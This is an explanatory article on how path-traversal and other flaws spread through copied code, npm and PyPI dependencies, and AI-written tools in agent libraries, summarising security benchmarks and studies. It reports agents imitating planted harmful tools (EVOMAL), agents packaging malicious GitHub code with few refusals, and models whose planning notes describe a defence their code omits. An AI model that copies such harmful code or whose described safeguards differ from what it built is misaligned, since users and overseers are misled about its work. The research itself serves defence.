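The vulnerable pattern appeared in Mozilla's developer documentation in 2015 and stayed there until 2022. It also appeared in a 2015 Stack Overflow answer, which was still vulnerable when the researchers checked. In 2016 it turned up under another Stack Overflow question, where a reader suspected the flaw but couldn't demonstrate it, so others assumed the code was safe. Several Node.js courses also taught it. The number of vulnerable projects grew until 2017 and again from 2019, when a popular free course came out, though the researchers say they would need more evidence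 to link the course to the later growth. The dates don't show which source each programmer used.

The developers who tested the code tried the right attack, but their tools changed the request before sending it. Web browsers and curl, a common program for sending web requests, remove `../` from an address, so a request for `/../../flag.txt` becomes a request for `/flag.txt` and the server never receives the dangerous part. The tester sees the attack fail and concludes that the server blocked it. The curl option `--path-as-is` turns this behavior off, and an attacker can use any program that sends the address unchanged.

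An agent that tests its own file server with an ordinary web client could make the same mistake. It would then store the tool with a record of a passed security test, which might lead later users to trust it more than if nobody had tested it.

### From public code into a model and back

Akhoundali and colleagues also asked several popular chatbots to write a static file server without outside libraries, repeating each request ten times per chatbot, and then attacked the resulting programs. When the request didn't mention security, 76 of 80 programs were vulnerable. After the researchers asked the chatbots, in the same conversation, to make the code secure, 42 of 80 were still vulnerable. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 were vulnerable.

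The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and several modes of Microsoft's Copilot from that period. These models are old, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates for current ones. Asking for a repair afterwards worked better overall than asking for secure code at the start, though the reverse was true for one Copilot mode.

The researchers conclude that the chatbots learned the pattern from public code. This is plausible, since models train on GitHub projects and Stack Overflow discussions, and He and colleagues cite work that traced vulnerable copied code into training data. But the experiment doesn't prove it. Joining a folder and a requested path is the obvious way to write such a server, and a model might do so without having seen this snippet. Separating the two explanations would require training similar models with and without the pattern and comparing their code.

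Either way, the flaw becomes harder to trace. When a programmer pastes the Gist into a project, a detector can compare the copy with the original. A model combines what it learned from many examples, and its output doesn't link to any of them. Correcting the Gist doesn't change models that are already trained, and the next model may still learn the pattern from the hundreds of projects that never fixed it. When people publish programs written by today's models, those programs can add to the flawed code that later models learn from.

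A tool library can therefore acquire a flaw that didn't come from any earlier tool. Suppose an agent with an empty library writes `serve_folder` and repeats the pattern. A complete record of the library's history would correctly show that the tool had no parent. Even if someone deleted the tool and everything derived from it, the same model might write the flaw again the next time a task called for a file server.

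## How flaws propagate through npm and PyPI dependencies

A program can also use other people's code without pasting it in, by naming a package that an installer fetches from a registry. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. This is reuse by call on a large scale, except that a repair reaches a program only when somebody installs the new version. Researchers can look up which packages in each registry depend on which others, so they can trace a flaw through a million packages, which they can't do with pasted snippets.

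### How an installer chooses versions

An npm package lists the name and version constraint of each dependency in `package.json`. Version numbers have three parts. By convention, developers raise the first when a change may break older programs, the second when they add features, and the third when they fix bugs. The constraint `1.4.1` accepts only that version, a restriction called pinning. The constraint `~1.4.0` accepts anything from 1.4.0 up to, but not including, 1.5.0, and `^1.4.0` accepts anything from 1.4.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. By default, npm installs the newest version that the constraint allows, then does the same for that package's own dependencies, and so on until nothing is missing. A package that a program needs only because another of its packages needs it is called a transitive dependency.

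Suppose a programmer publishes the code of `unpack_archive` as a package called `archive-kit`, and that versions 1.4.0 and 1.4.1 have the path traversal flaw. Two applications use it through other packages:

```
report-app  ->  dataset-loader ^2.0.0  ->  archive-kit ^1.4.0
admin-app   ->  backup-tool ^3.0.0     ->  archive-kit 1.4.1
```

Both applications install `archive-kit` 1.4.1, although neither names it and their developers may never have heard of it.

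The maintainer then releases version 1.4.2, which checks each path. The next fresh install of `report-app` fetches it, without anyone editing `report-app` or `dataset-loader`. But `admin-app` still gets 1.4.1, because `backup-tool` accepts nothing else. Loosening the constraint in `admin-app` wouldn't help, so its developers have to wait for a `backup-tool` release that accepts 1.4.2 or stop using `backup-tool`.

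A third application, `office-suite`, needs both `backup-tool` and `dataset-loader`. *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that npm processes dependencies in alphabetical order and reuses an installed package if its version satisfies the next constraint. npm therefore processes `backup-tool` first and installs `archive-kit` 1.4.1. That version also satisfies `dataset-loader`'s constraint, `^1.4.0`, so npm doesn't look for a newer one. As a result, the pin in `backup-tool` keeps `dataset-loader` from getting the fix, even though `dataset-loader` would have accepted it. Python's installer, pip, also chooses 1.4.1, but it does so because it needs one version that satisfies every constraint, and only 1.4.1 does.

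Many npm projects also have a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in the tree, so everyone who installs from it gets the same code. But, as Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Small World with High Risks*, npm doesn't install a fix until somebody regenerates the file. So `report-app` can stay on 1.4.1 even though its constraints all allow 1.4.2.

### How far flaws reach in npm

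Decan, Mens and Constantinou (2018) examined nearly 400 security reports from a six-year period in *On the impact of security vulnerabilities in the npm package dependency network*, an early large study of a registry with more than 610,000 packages. They considered only direct dependencies, so in the example they would find `dataset-loader` and `backup-tool` but miss all three applications.

Zimmermann and colleagues counted both direct and indirect dependencies in npm. In April 2018, the average package named 2.8 others and brought in about 80 altogether. The five most widely used packages each had between 134,774 and 166,086 others depending on them, directly or indirectly. Using 609 public security advisories, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that for most of npm's history, between 30% and 40% of packages relied on one with a known flaw and no fix. That estimate can include packages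 that install a version without the flaw, because their graph connects package names, not versions. The set of advisories also depended heavily on who was looking for flaws. A single research project had reported 120 of them, all for path traversal.

Liu and colleagues collected 10.9 million versions of 1.1 million npm packages, up to the end of 2020, and wrote a program that imitates how npm chooses dependency versions. In a test against about 82,000 real installations, 90.6% of the dependency trees it produced were identical to npm's, compared with 53.3% for a widely used tool that ignores some of npm's rules. Only 14,651 versions contained any of 815 published vulnerabilities in their own code, but 2,711,222 versions, a quarter of the total, would install one through their dependencies. For 16% of packages, even the latest version would install one. In two-thirds of the affected versions,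 none of the direct dependencies was itself vulnerable, so a developer who checked only the packages named in `package.json` would have missed the vulnerability.

The newest large measurement is *Original Sin of npm* by Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), which drew a random sample from a list of all npm packages in September 2023 and removed those that had since disappeared or that npm had marked as deprecated or malicious. Of the remaining 1,077,946 packages, 21.6% had at least one known flaw somewhere in their dependencies. Liu and colleagues found 16% for latest versions, but they checked for 815 vulnerabilities instead of about 1,500, so the increase may show only that people had found more flaws.

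Just 23 flaws account for half of the 2.15 million occurrences. Removing the five most common flaws would have eliminated at least one flaw from 42% of the affected packages, but it would have left only 8.5% of them free of known flaws, because many packages had several. Removing the 200 most common would have left 74% of them free of known flaws.

Robinson and colleagues also report that each affected package influences 3.6 others on average. They seem to have calculated this by dividing 50% by 13.9%, because 13.9% of the packages affected by the 20 most common flaws account for 50% of the coverage. This ratio measures how concentrated the problem is, not how many packages inherit a flaw from each affected one, which would be useful for predicting spread.

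### Flaws that PyPI packages require or permit

For PyPI, the newest large study is by Mahon, Hou and Yao (2025), in *PyPitfall*, who separate packages that must install a flawed version from those that merely may. Let $S$ be the set of versions that a package's constraint allows and $V$ the set of versions with the flaw. The package has a guaranteed exposure if

$$S \subseteq V,$$

because every successful installation then includes the flaw. It has a potential exposure if $S$ contains both flawed and safe versions.

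After `archive-kit` is repaired, $V$ is {1.4.0, 1.4.1}. Exposure is guaranteed for `backup-tool`, whose $S$ is {1.4.1}, but only potential for `dataset-loader`, whose $S$ also includes the fixed version, 1.4.2. A fresh installation of `dataset-loader` would normally get the fix, but if 1.4.1 is already on the machine, pip leaves it there because it satisfies the constraint.

Mahon and colleagues used pip to plan the installation of 616,266 packages without installing them, which worked for 378,573. The rest failed, for example because dependencies no longer existed. The researchers checked for only 67 vulnerabilities and found that, of those 378,573 packages, 4,655 (1.2%) had a guaranteed exposure and another 141,044 (37%) had a potential one. urllib3, a library for sending web requests, was involved in 71% of the potential exposures. The flawed packages were usually deep in the dependency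 tree, on average 4.1 levels down for guaranteed exposures and 6.2 for potential ones, although the average tree had only 2.3 levels.

The count of 4,655 is more reliable than the larger one, which includes every package that could install a flawed version, though many of them probably install a safe one. Mahon and colleagues also checked each version constraint against the flawed versions separately, so they may have counted a version that another constraint in the same dependency tree rules out. A longer list of vulnerabilities would raise both counts.

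### Discovery, repair and update

A flaw stays in use until someone discovers it, the maintainer releases a fix and dependent projects install it. *Empirical Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Python Packages* (Alfadel, Costa and Shihab, 2023) measured all three delays for PyPI, using 1,396 vulnerability reports for 698 packages and checking how quickly 2,224 Python projects on GitHub updated. It quotes npm's first two delays from *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems Dependency Networks* (Zerouali and colleagues, 2021). The third npm figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured something slightly different.

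| Delay | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| From the first flawed release to discovery | 26 months (median) | 39 months (median) |
| From discovery to a fixed release | 11 days (median) | 2 months (median) |
| Until dependents are free of the flaw | 371 days on average after it enters the tree, if it leaves at all | 7 months to update |

Discovery takes the longest. By the time someone found a flaw, half of the PyPI packages had it in at least 84% of their versions, so going back to an older version rarely helped. Critical flaws took a median of 64 months to find, and high-severity flaws took 30. Some of these delays may be overestimated. For a flaw in the image library pillow, the vulnerability report lists every version before 6.2.2 as affected, so Alfadel and colleagues date the flaw from version 1.0.0. The flaw may be newer if the person who wrote the report didn't check the old versions.

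Maintainers usually fix flaws quickly once they know about them. PyPI's median fix time of two months excludes the 19% of flaws that already had a fix when someone reported them. But in 41% of cases, the flaw became public before a fix was available, which gave attackers a chance to exploit it first.

Robinson and colleagues report much longer times for npm. Half of the flaws in their data still had no fix 59 months after the first flawed release, counting the time for both discovery and repair. In the older npm data, the median times for discovery and repair add up to just over 26 months. The studies used different flaws and databases, so it isn't clear which is closer to the truth. In the newer data, 83% of flaws had a fix before they became public, so people who update promptly, rather than waiting for a warning, are often protected before they hear of the problem.

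To measure the third delay, Liu and colleagues took 53,541 versions of popular or heavily connected npm packages and worked out what npm would have installed each time something in the dependency tree changed. Flaws entered these trees 243,448 times. In 60% of cases the flaw later left, after an average of 371 days, and in the other 40% it was still there at the end of the study period. The 371 days are counted from when the flaw entered, often long before anyone knew about it, so they include some of the time for discovery and repair. They are also based on a fresh installation on each date, so a project with a lock file could keep the flaw for longer.

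Pinned versions lengthen this last delay. Liu and colleagues found a pinned version in 53% of the dependency chains that still had their flaw, compared with 26% of those that had lost it. This is a correlation, but the `backup-tool` example shows how a pin would cause it. Pins aren't the whole explanation, because in 62% of the chains that kept their flaw, the latest version of the flawed package was still vulnerable, so a looser constraint would have made no difference.

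Developers have good reasons to pin dependency versions. An update can break a working program, and Robinson and colleagues warn that a new release may have had little security review. They still recommend constraints that allow small updates, because their data suggest that slow adoption of fixes does more harm than slow repair.

### Do the dependents ever run the flawed code?

All these counts can overstate the risk, because an application may install a flawed package without using the flawed function. For example, `report-app` may use `dataset-loader` only to read spreadsheets, never to unpack an archive. The flawed function is then on the disk, but an attacker can't reach it through the application. Liu and colleagues and Robinson and colleagues both acknowledge that their figures include such cases.

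Warnings about harmless cases also take up developers' time. In the survey *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), npm developers complained of "too much noise" in security notifications, which makes real threats harder to pick out.

Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, tested the objection on Maven, a large Java registry. For each of about three million package versions released between September 2021 and September 2022, they built a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, that covered the package and all its transitive dependencies. They then searched each graph for a chain of calls leading to a function that a security fix had changed. The analysis took about two months on a server with two 64-core processors.

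| Package versions in Maven | Depend on the flawed package | Can call the flawed function |
|---|---|---|
| Any flaw, all dependencies | about 1.1 million | about 14,000 |
| Any flaw, direct dependencies only | 369,000 | about 7,600 |
| The ten most widespread flaws, added up | 786,921 | 4,485 |
| One flaw in netty-codec-http | 142,177 | 90 |
| One flaw in dom4j | 47,820 | 1,438 |

Only about 1.2% of the affected versions could reach the flawed code. The row for the ten flaws counts a version twice if it has two of them. Counting only the versions that can reach the flawed code also changes how the flaws rank. The netty flaw appears three times as widespread as the dom4j flaw, but 16 times as many versions can call the flawed dom4j function. Because the proportion varies between flaws, it would be wrong to correct an npm count by dividing it by 80.

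Some of the 14,000 may also be harmless, because Mir and colleagues treated every function that isn't private as a possible starting point, and some of the chains they found may never run in practice. The count could also be too low, because they could mark a flawed function only if they found the code change that fixed it, which wasn't always possible. But even if the true number were ten times higher, nearly nine in ten of the affected versions would still have no route to the flaw.

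The objection therefore holds for Java packages, and probably for much of npm and PyPI, though the reduction there could differ. A safe result can also go out of date. If the next version of `dataset-loader` unpacks archives automatically, `report-app` becomes vulnerable even though its own code hasn't changed.

The reduction would probably be much smaller in an agent's tool library. A Java package can contain hundreds of functions, but each user needs only a few. A stored tool usually does one job, so nearly every tool that calls `unpack_archive` runs the flawed loop.

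### Repairs and new flaws use the same route

When packages declare their dependencies, those affected by a flaw can be listed without searching code for clones, and one new release can repair many of them. In the npm dependency trees that Liu and colleagues studied, 60% of flaws later disappeared because a newer version of a dependency came in, without any edit to the top-level package. In the large study of orphan vulnerabilities by Reid, Rahkema and Walden, only 3.3% of flawed copies of files had later received the fixed version. The two studies chose their cases differently, but the gap is large.

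New flaws spread the same way. About 93% of the flaws in those npm trees had entered before anyone publicly disclosed them, so checking against a list of known vulnerabilities would have missed them. In July 2018, an attacker used a stolen account to release a malicious version of eslint-scope, part of a popular tool for checking JavaScript. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that more than 100,000 packages depended on eslint-scope, including those that used it only during development, though this figure doesn't measure how many installed the malicious version. A mistake in an ordinary update could have reached the same packages and might have gone unnoticed for years.

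If an agent's library keeps only the current text of each tool, `fetch_dataset` runs whatever code is now stored under the name `unpack_archive`, as if it had declared a constraint that accepts every future version. A repair therefore reaches every caller on its next run, without the seven-month wait found on PyPI, but so does a later rewrite that omits the check. Keeping old versions and letting tools pin them would slow the spread of a bad rewrite. However, a tool pinned to a flawed version would miss the repair, as `backup-tool` did.

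## Experiments with agents that write, reuse and imitate tools

A flaw in a stored tool may come from an earlier tool, or the model may have introduced it when writing the new one. Researchers can measure how often models write flawed code by giving them programming tasks and attacking the code they produce. Tracing a flaw from a stored tool into later work is harder because it requires an agent with a tool library and a series of related tasks.

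### How often current models write insecure code

`unpack_archive` would pass ordinary functional tests, so security benchmarks test each program for both function and security. In one of them, BaxBench, a model writes a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server. Testers start the backend in an isolated environment, check that its features work, and attack it with exploits written by experts (*MACGen*, 2026). An application counts as correct and secure only if it passes the functional tests and every exploit fails (*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, 2026).

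Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks that are closer to everyday programming. Each task asks an agent to add a feature to a real open-source project. A programmer had once introduced a vulnerability when adding the same feature, so the researchers knew which flaw to test for. The agent program SWE-Agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57% of the tasks but secure code in only 11.8%, so 79.3% of the working solutions had the flaw, according to Zhao's slides for the machine-learning conference ICML. Across all 12 combinations of agent and model, the agents produced secure code in fewer than 10% of the tasks on average.

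The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes on newer models. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* has 200 tasks from 108 Python projects and covers 77 CWE types. According to *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026), each agent gets one attempt per task. It is told to follow good security practice, but not that the code once needed a security fix. Its solution then has to pass functional tests and hidden tests that came with the original fix.

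Many of those fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs rejects a solution if the agent looked up the fix or the model recalled it, which lowers some models' scores substantially. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's security score fell from 46.4% to 32.4% after these rejections. The most recent result, from November 2026, is in Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*.

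The table gives selected results without the rejected solutions, ordered roughly from the oldest model to the newest. The last column is the secure rate divided by the working rate.

| Model | Agent program | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-Agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cursor | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
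| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Code | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

Models have improved. About one in seven of Claude Sonnet 4's working solutions was secure, compared with more than two in five for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. But more than half of the working code from those three still had the flaw. Fable 5.2's higher figure, 57%, probably doesn't mean its code is safer. Its secure rate is the same as Fable 5.1's, but Endor Labs lowered its working rate by rejecting 63 solutions because the model had recalled the fix.

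Some of the flaws are hard to notice. In one task, the agent has to make the error log of Home Assistant, a home automation program, available over the web. The original code served the log through a route that skips the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. The log still appeared correctly, so a functional test would pass. Another task involves html-sanitizer, which removes dangerous code from web pages. It used to remove dangerous tags before converting unusual characters to standard ones. An attacker could write `<script>` in full-width characters, which the removal step missed and the conversion step turned into a working tag. When Compagna reported on Fable 5.1, no other model on the leaderboard had solved either task securely.

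The benchmark contains only tasks that a programmer once got wrong, so these rates don't show that more than half of an agent's library is flawed. Many stored tools, such as one that adds up a column of figures, give an attacker little to exploit. The rates are a better guide to tools that handle archives, file names, web addresses or other untrusted input. Even a solution that passes may have flaws that the hidden tests don't cover.

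Endor Labs sells security products for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in low scores. Still, its result for SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 is fairly close to Zhao and colleagues' result for the same agent and model.

Another series of tests found much less progress. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* reports an average security pass rate of 56%, which has barely changed between editions. GPT-5.5 reached 68%, but six of the 11 models in the summer 2026 edition scored between 50% and 53%. The series uses a different scoring method from SusVibes, so their percentages aren't comparable.

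The program that runs the model also affects how often its code is secure. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports a secure rate of 29% for Fable 5 in Cursor and 19.6% in Claude Code, where the score was lower partly because of timeouts. A study of how often an agent stores flawed tools would therefore have to test the whole agent, including that program.

### Models that know the defence and leave it out

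A lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain these scores. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov that tested four models on SusVibes and a second benchmark, CyberSecEval. The models were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They solved between 83% and 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but said it had no influence on the tests or conclusions.

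When Kabanov asked the models directly, they could often name the right defence. In several cases, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes but then wrote vulnerable code. They also reproduced flaws that were publicly known before the models were trained.

This could cause trouble in a tool library. Suppose the model's plan for `unpack_archive` includes a check on every path, but the code doesn't. If the agent stores the plan as the tool's description, a later search for a safe archive tool will find this one. An agent that reads only the description before running the tool won't discover that the check is missing.

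Kabanov also tried to close the gap. A general instruction to follow security best practice raised the secure rate on the tasks in real projects by only one to eight percentage points. Telling the model to reason harder halved the number of working solutions without making the code more secure. Making the model list likely threats before it wrote any code helped more, bringing the secure rate to between 43% and 49%. A security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, but took four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

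Results for more specific warnings are mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, hints about the relevant CWE type raised the secure rate by only about three points and lowered the working rate by as much as seven. On BaxBench, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* found a larger benefit from giving the model a set of relevant security requirements. These made the code about as secure as a reminder written to match the tests did. Such a reminder gives the model an unrealistic advantage, because a programmer doesn't normally know how an attacker will proceed.

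### A stored tool in its second task

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, based on the design of Alita, that could write a tool during one task and use it in the next. The researchers prepared 25 cases, each with two similar tasks and a different type of flaw from the benchmark CWEval.

One case closely resembles the `unpack_archive` example. The user first asks the agent to extract a TAR file to a given folder, and the agent may write a tool to do this. The user then asks it to unpack another archive, which might contain a file name such as `../etc/passwd`. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed how the agent handled this second task. If it judged the agent's behaviour unsafe, it attributed this either to a vulnerable tool or to unsafe use of a sound one, which usually meant that the agent had left out a check between steps.

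| Model | Unsafe in the second task | Because of a flawed tool | Because of unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

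The average rate across the eight models, 65.5%, is a fairer summary than the rate of over 76% that the paper's introduction gives for agents built on leading models. Only GPT-4o, the worst of the eight, reached 76%.

In about a third of the runs, the agent wrote a flawed tool, kept it, and behaved unsafely in the next task because of it. The share of flawed tools may be higher, since the 34.5% leaves out any that caused no trouble in the second task. The rates don't show whether the library made unsafe behavior more likely, because the table covers only agents that could store tools. An agent that had to write new code for the second task might have made the same mistake.

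Unsafe use of a sound tool was almost as common, and repairing the tool wouldn't prevent it. In one example from Shao and colleagues' small set of more realistic cases, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data using a fixed list of types, including names and phone numbers. It later used the tool to make medical records anonymous, but the tool left in ages and postcodes, which together can be enough to identify a patient. The list had suited the customer data, so the tool might well have passed a check before it was stored. Shao and colleagues therefore suggest a second check when an agent reuses a tool in a new setting, though they didn't test this.

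### The uncertainty left by 25 cases

Each model had only 25 cases, so one case changes its rate by four percentage points. A 95% confidence interval gives a rough idea of how far chance could have moved the result. For small samples, statisticians often use Wilson's formula,

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96. With $n = 25$, the results for the models at either end of the table are:

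| Result | Cases | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unsafe overall | 19 of 25 | 76% | 57% to 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unsafe overall | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |
| GPT-4o, flawed tool | 12 of 25 | 48% | 30% to 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, flawed tool | 6 of 25 | 24% | 11% to 43% |

The intervals for the two models overlap, so the ranking is weak evidence that one is safer than the other. The average over all eight models is based on 200 runs, 131 of them unsafe. It may be less precise than 200 independent runs would make it, because all the models worked on the same 25 cases, and a different choice of cases could have raised or lowered every rate at once.

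The formula also does not account for mistakes by the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to decide whether an agent's behaviour was unsafe. BaxBench, by contrast, relies on attacks that either succeed or fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself one of the eight models tested and had the lowest unsafe rate. That may be a coincidence, but a model acting as judge can overlook mistakes that it makes itself.

The models are old by now. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also appear on Endor Labs' leaderboard, with secure rates between 4.5% and 7.8%, far below those of the newest models. Repeating the experiment with newer models would probably turn up fewer flawed tools. The effect on unsafe tool use is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the agent detects that a new task needs a check the old one didn't.

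### Tools made from other people's code

Agents also make tools out of code they find online. To test whether agents notice harmful code, Shao and colleagues added malicious code to eight popular GitHub projects, creating 371 altered samples. They turned each sample into a single text, asked the agent to package it as a tool, and counted how often it refused because of the danger.

| Model | Refused |
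|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27% |

A rate of 0.27% is one refusal in 371. Even Qwen3-235B, the most cautious model, packaged 344 of the samples.

Shao and colleagues then told two models to assess the project's safety before packaging it and to refuse if they found it unsafe. Refusals rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could therefore recognise much of the dangerous code, but hadn't checked for it until told to. All the samples were malicious, so these figures don't show how many harmless projects the models would refuse.

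An accidental flaw is probably harder to catch this way, because the model would have to notice a missing check instead of a hostile instruction.

### Imitation of planted tools

The two-task experiment tested agents that reuse a stored tool by calling it. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead studied agents that read a stored tool and then write their own. The researchers planted harmful tools in a library and counted how many of the agent's new tools repeated the harmful code. The code could spread this way even if the agent never ran the planted tool.

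The agents retrieve and store tools much as Voyager does, and for each task they either run a stored tool or write a new one. Wu and colleagues tested six models on 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of reported problems in real software projects. Depending on the model, 31 to 64 of the tasks (20.3% to 41.8%) ended with a new harmful tool in the library.

By the end, the libraries contained 4.9 to 9.0 times as many harmful tools as Wu and colleagues had planted. These ratios are consistent with a starting number of eight, since adding 31 new tools makes 39 and adding 64 makes 72. Each planted tool thus led to about four to eight new ones on average over the whole run. Some of the new tools may have come from other new tools, so these averages aren't reproduction numbers, which count only the new flawed tools that one flawed tool leads to in the next round of work.

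The agent named the new tools itself, so a search of the library for the names of all eight planted tools would have found none of the new ones.

### Reach and willingness to copy

An agent can imitate a tool only if the search puts that tool in front of it. In Wu and colleagues' definition, a new tool counts as a case of imitation only if the agent had retrieved a planted tool for the same task and repeated its pattern. The share of tasks that add a harmful tool is therefore

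$$r \times c,$$

where $r$ is the share of tasks for which the agent retrieves a planted tool, and $c$ is the share of those tasks in which it then writes a new tool with the same pattern. The first number measures the tool's reach, and the second measures the model's willingness to copy it.

Two libraries can have the same rate for different reasons. An agent that retrieves a planted tool for 90% of its tasks and imitates it in 30% of those has a rate of 27%, and so does an agent that retrieves the tool for 30% of its tasks and imitates it in 90% of those. A more careful model could lower the rate substantially in both libraries, but the second is at greater risk if the agent starts to get tasks that match the planted tool more closely.

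Wu and colleagues tested this danger with planted tools that closely matched one family of tasks, and the rate on those tasks rose to as much as 86.7%. Since $r$ can't be greater than 1, the model with that result must have imitated a planted tool in at least 86.7% of the tasks for which it retrieved one. In the main test, no model had a rate above 41.8%. If this model was just as willing to copy there, it retrieved planted tools for at most about 48% of its tasks, because $0.418 / 0.867 \approx 0.48$. Limited retrieval would then have lowered the rate more than any caution by the model.

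How far an accidental flaw spreads depends on what its tool is for and on the size of the library. An agent that mostly edits spreadsheets will seldom retrieve `unpack_archive`, while one that mostly downloads datasets may retrieve it in half its tasks. Voyager always retrieves the five closest programs, so if its library has few programs that deal with files, it may show the model an archive tool when the task is to rename a folder. The model might then copy how the tool builds a path. In a larger library, five other programs could match the task better and keep the archive tool out of the prompt.

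### After the planted tools were removed

Wu and colleagues also ran the agents for five rounds and removed the planted tools from the library along the way. For three of the six models, the harmful code kept spreading because the agents were now imitating tools they had written themselves. In round five, Qwen3 still added a harmful tool in 68% of tasks. The other three models' libraries recovered.

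After the removal, the spread depended on how often agents retrieved the harmful tools they had written themselves. Each tool's description matched the task it was written for. If later tasks were similar, the agent would keep retrieving these tools, and each new copy would make the next retrieval more likely. If later tasks were different, or if the agent had also stored many harmless tools that matched them better, the harmful ones would gradually drop out of the search results without anyone deleting them. The code would also have died out if the model rarely copied what it retrieved. Either retrieval or copying could therefore explain why three libraries recovered and three didn't.

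Removing the source has limited effect because its copies remain, just as fixing OpenSSL or libpng didn't fix the copies of their files. A copied libpng file in an abandoned project mostly stays where it is, but an agent may read a forgotten tool in its library and write another like it.

Wu and colleagues got much better results with a fixed instruction that discouraged the agent from copying in this way. In their tests, it cut the rate to 6.7% or less without a statistically significant loss in completed tasks. They describe it as a soft control whose effect varies between models, and combine it with a gate that holds back unsigned tools. They wrote the instruction with their own planted tools in mind, so it may be less effective against unanticipated flaws.

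### How well an accidental flaw might spread

Wu and colleagues designed their planted tools to encourage imitation, so the rates of 20.3% to 41.8% don't apply directly to accidental flaws. When they tested harmful code without that design, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still repeated it in 11.1% of tasks, compared with 41.8% for the full design.

The 11.1% seems closer to what might happen with ordinary code, but it is uncertain. Wu and colleagues also ran a control without any harmful code, and report that the models' rates were up to 32 percentage points higher than in the control. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 41.8%, so the control must have produced a match in roughly 10% of tasks or more. The 11.1% is 17 of 153 tasks, with a 95% Wilson interval of 7% to 17%, which includes 10%. Much of the 11.1% may therefore be resemblance that would have arisen without the harmful code.

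Accidental flaws may spread less easily than planted code, though there are also reasons to expect the opposite. Nothing in `unpack_archive` encourages a model to repeat the function's flaw. A capable model may also know the right check and add it without being asked, as the newest models do in about two-fifths of their working solutions to the SusVibes tasks.

On the other hand, a model can leave out harmful code and still have a working tool, because that code has nothing to do with the task. But the flawed loop in `unpack_archive` is the part that unpacks the archive. A model learning from the tool has to read those lines, and if it follows them faithfully, it reproduces the flaw. The lines also contain nothing hostile that might make a model refuse.

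Models can leave a flaw in place even when asked to fix it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities in real software. They varied the instructions and how the models worked. Some runs allowed one attempt, others let the model revise its patch after feedback from a validator, and others let it explore freely. Few patches closed every known route of attack without breaking anything else. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths through the code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but didn't address the cause.

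The missing check in `unpack_archive` is much easier to add than fixes for the complex vulnerabilities chosen by Mierczuk and colleagues. But their models had a clear instruction to remove the flaw. An agent that reads `unpack_archive` before writing `restore_snapshot` has no such instruction and may not suspect a flaw.

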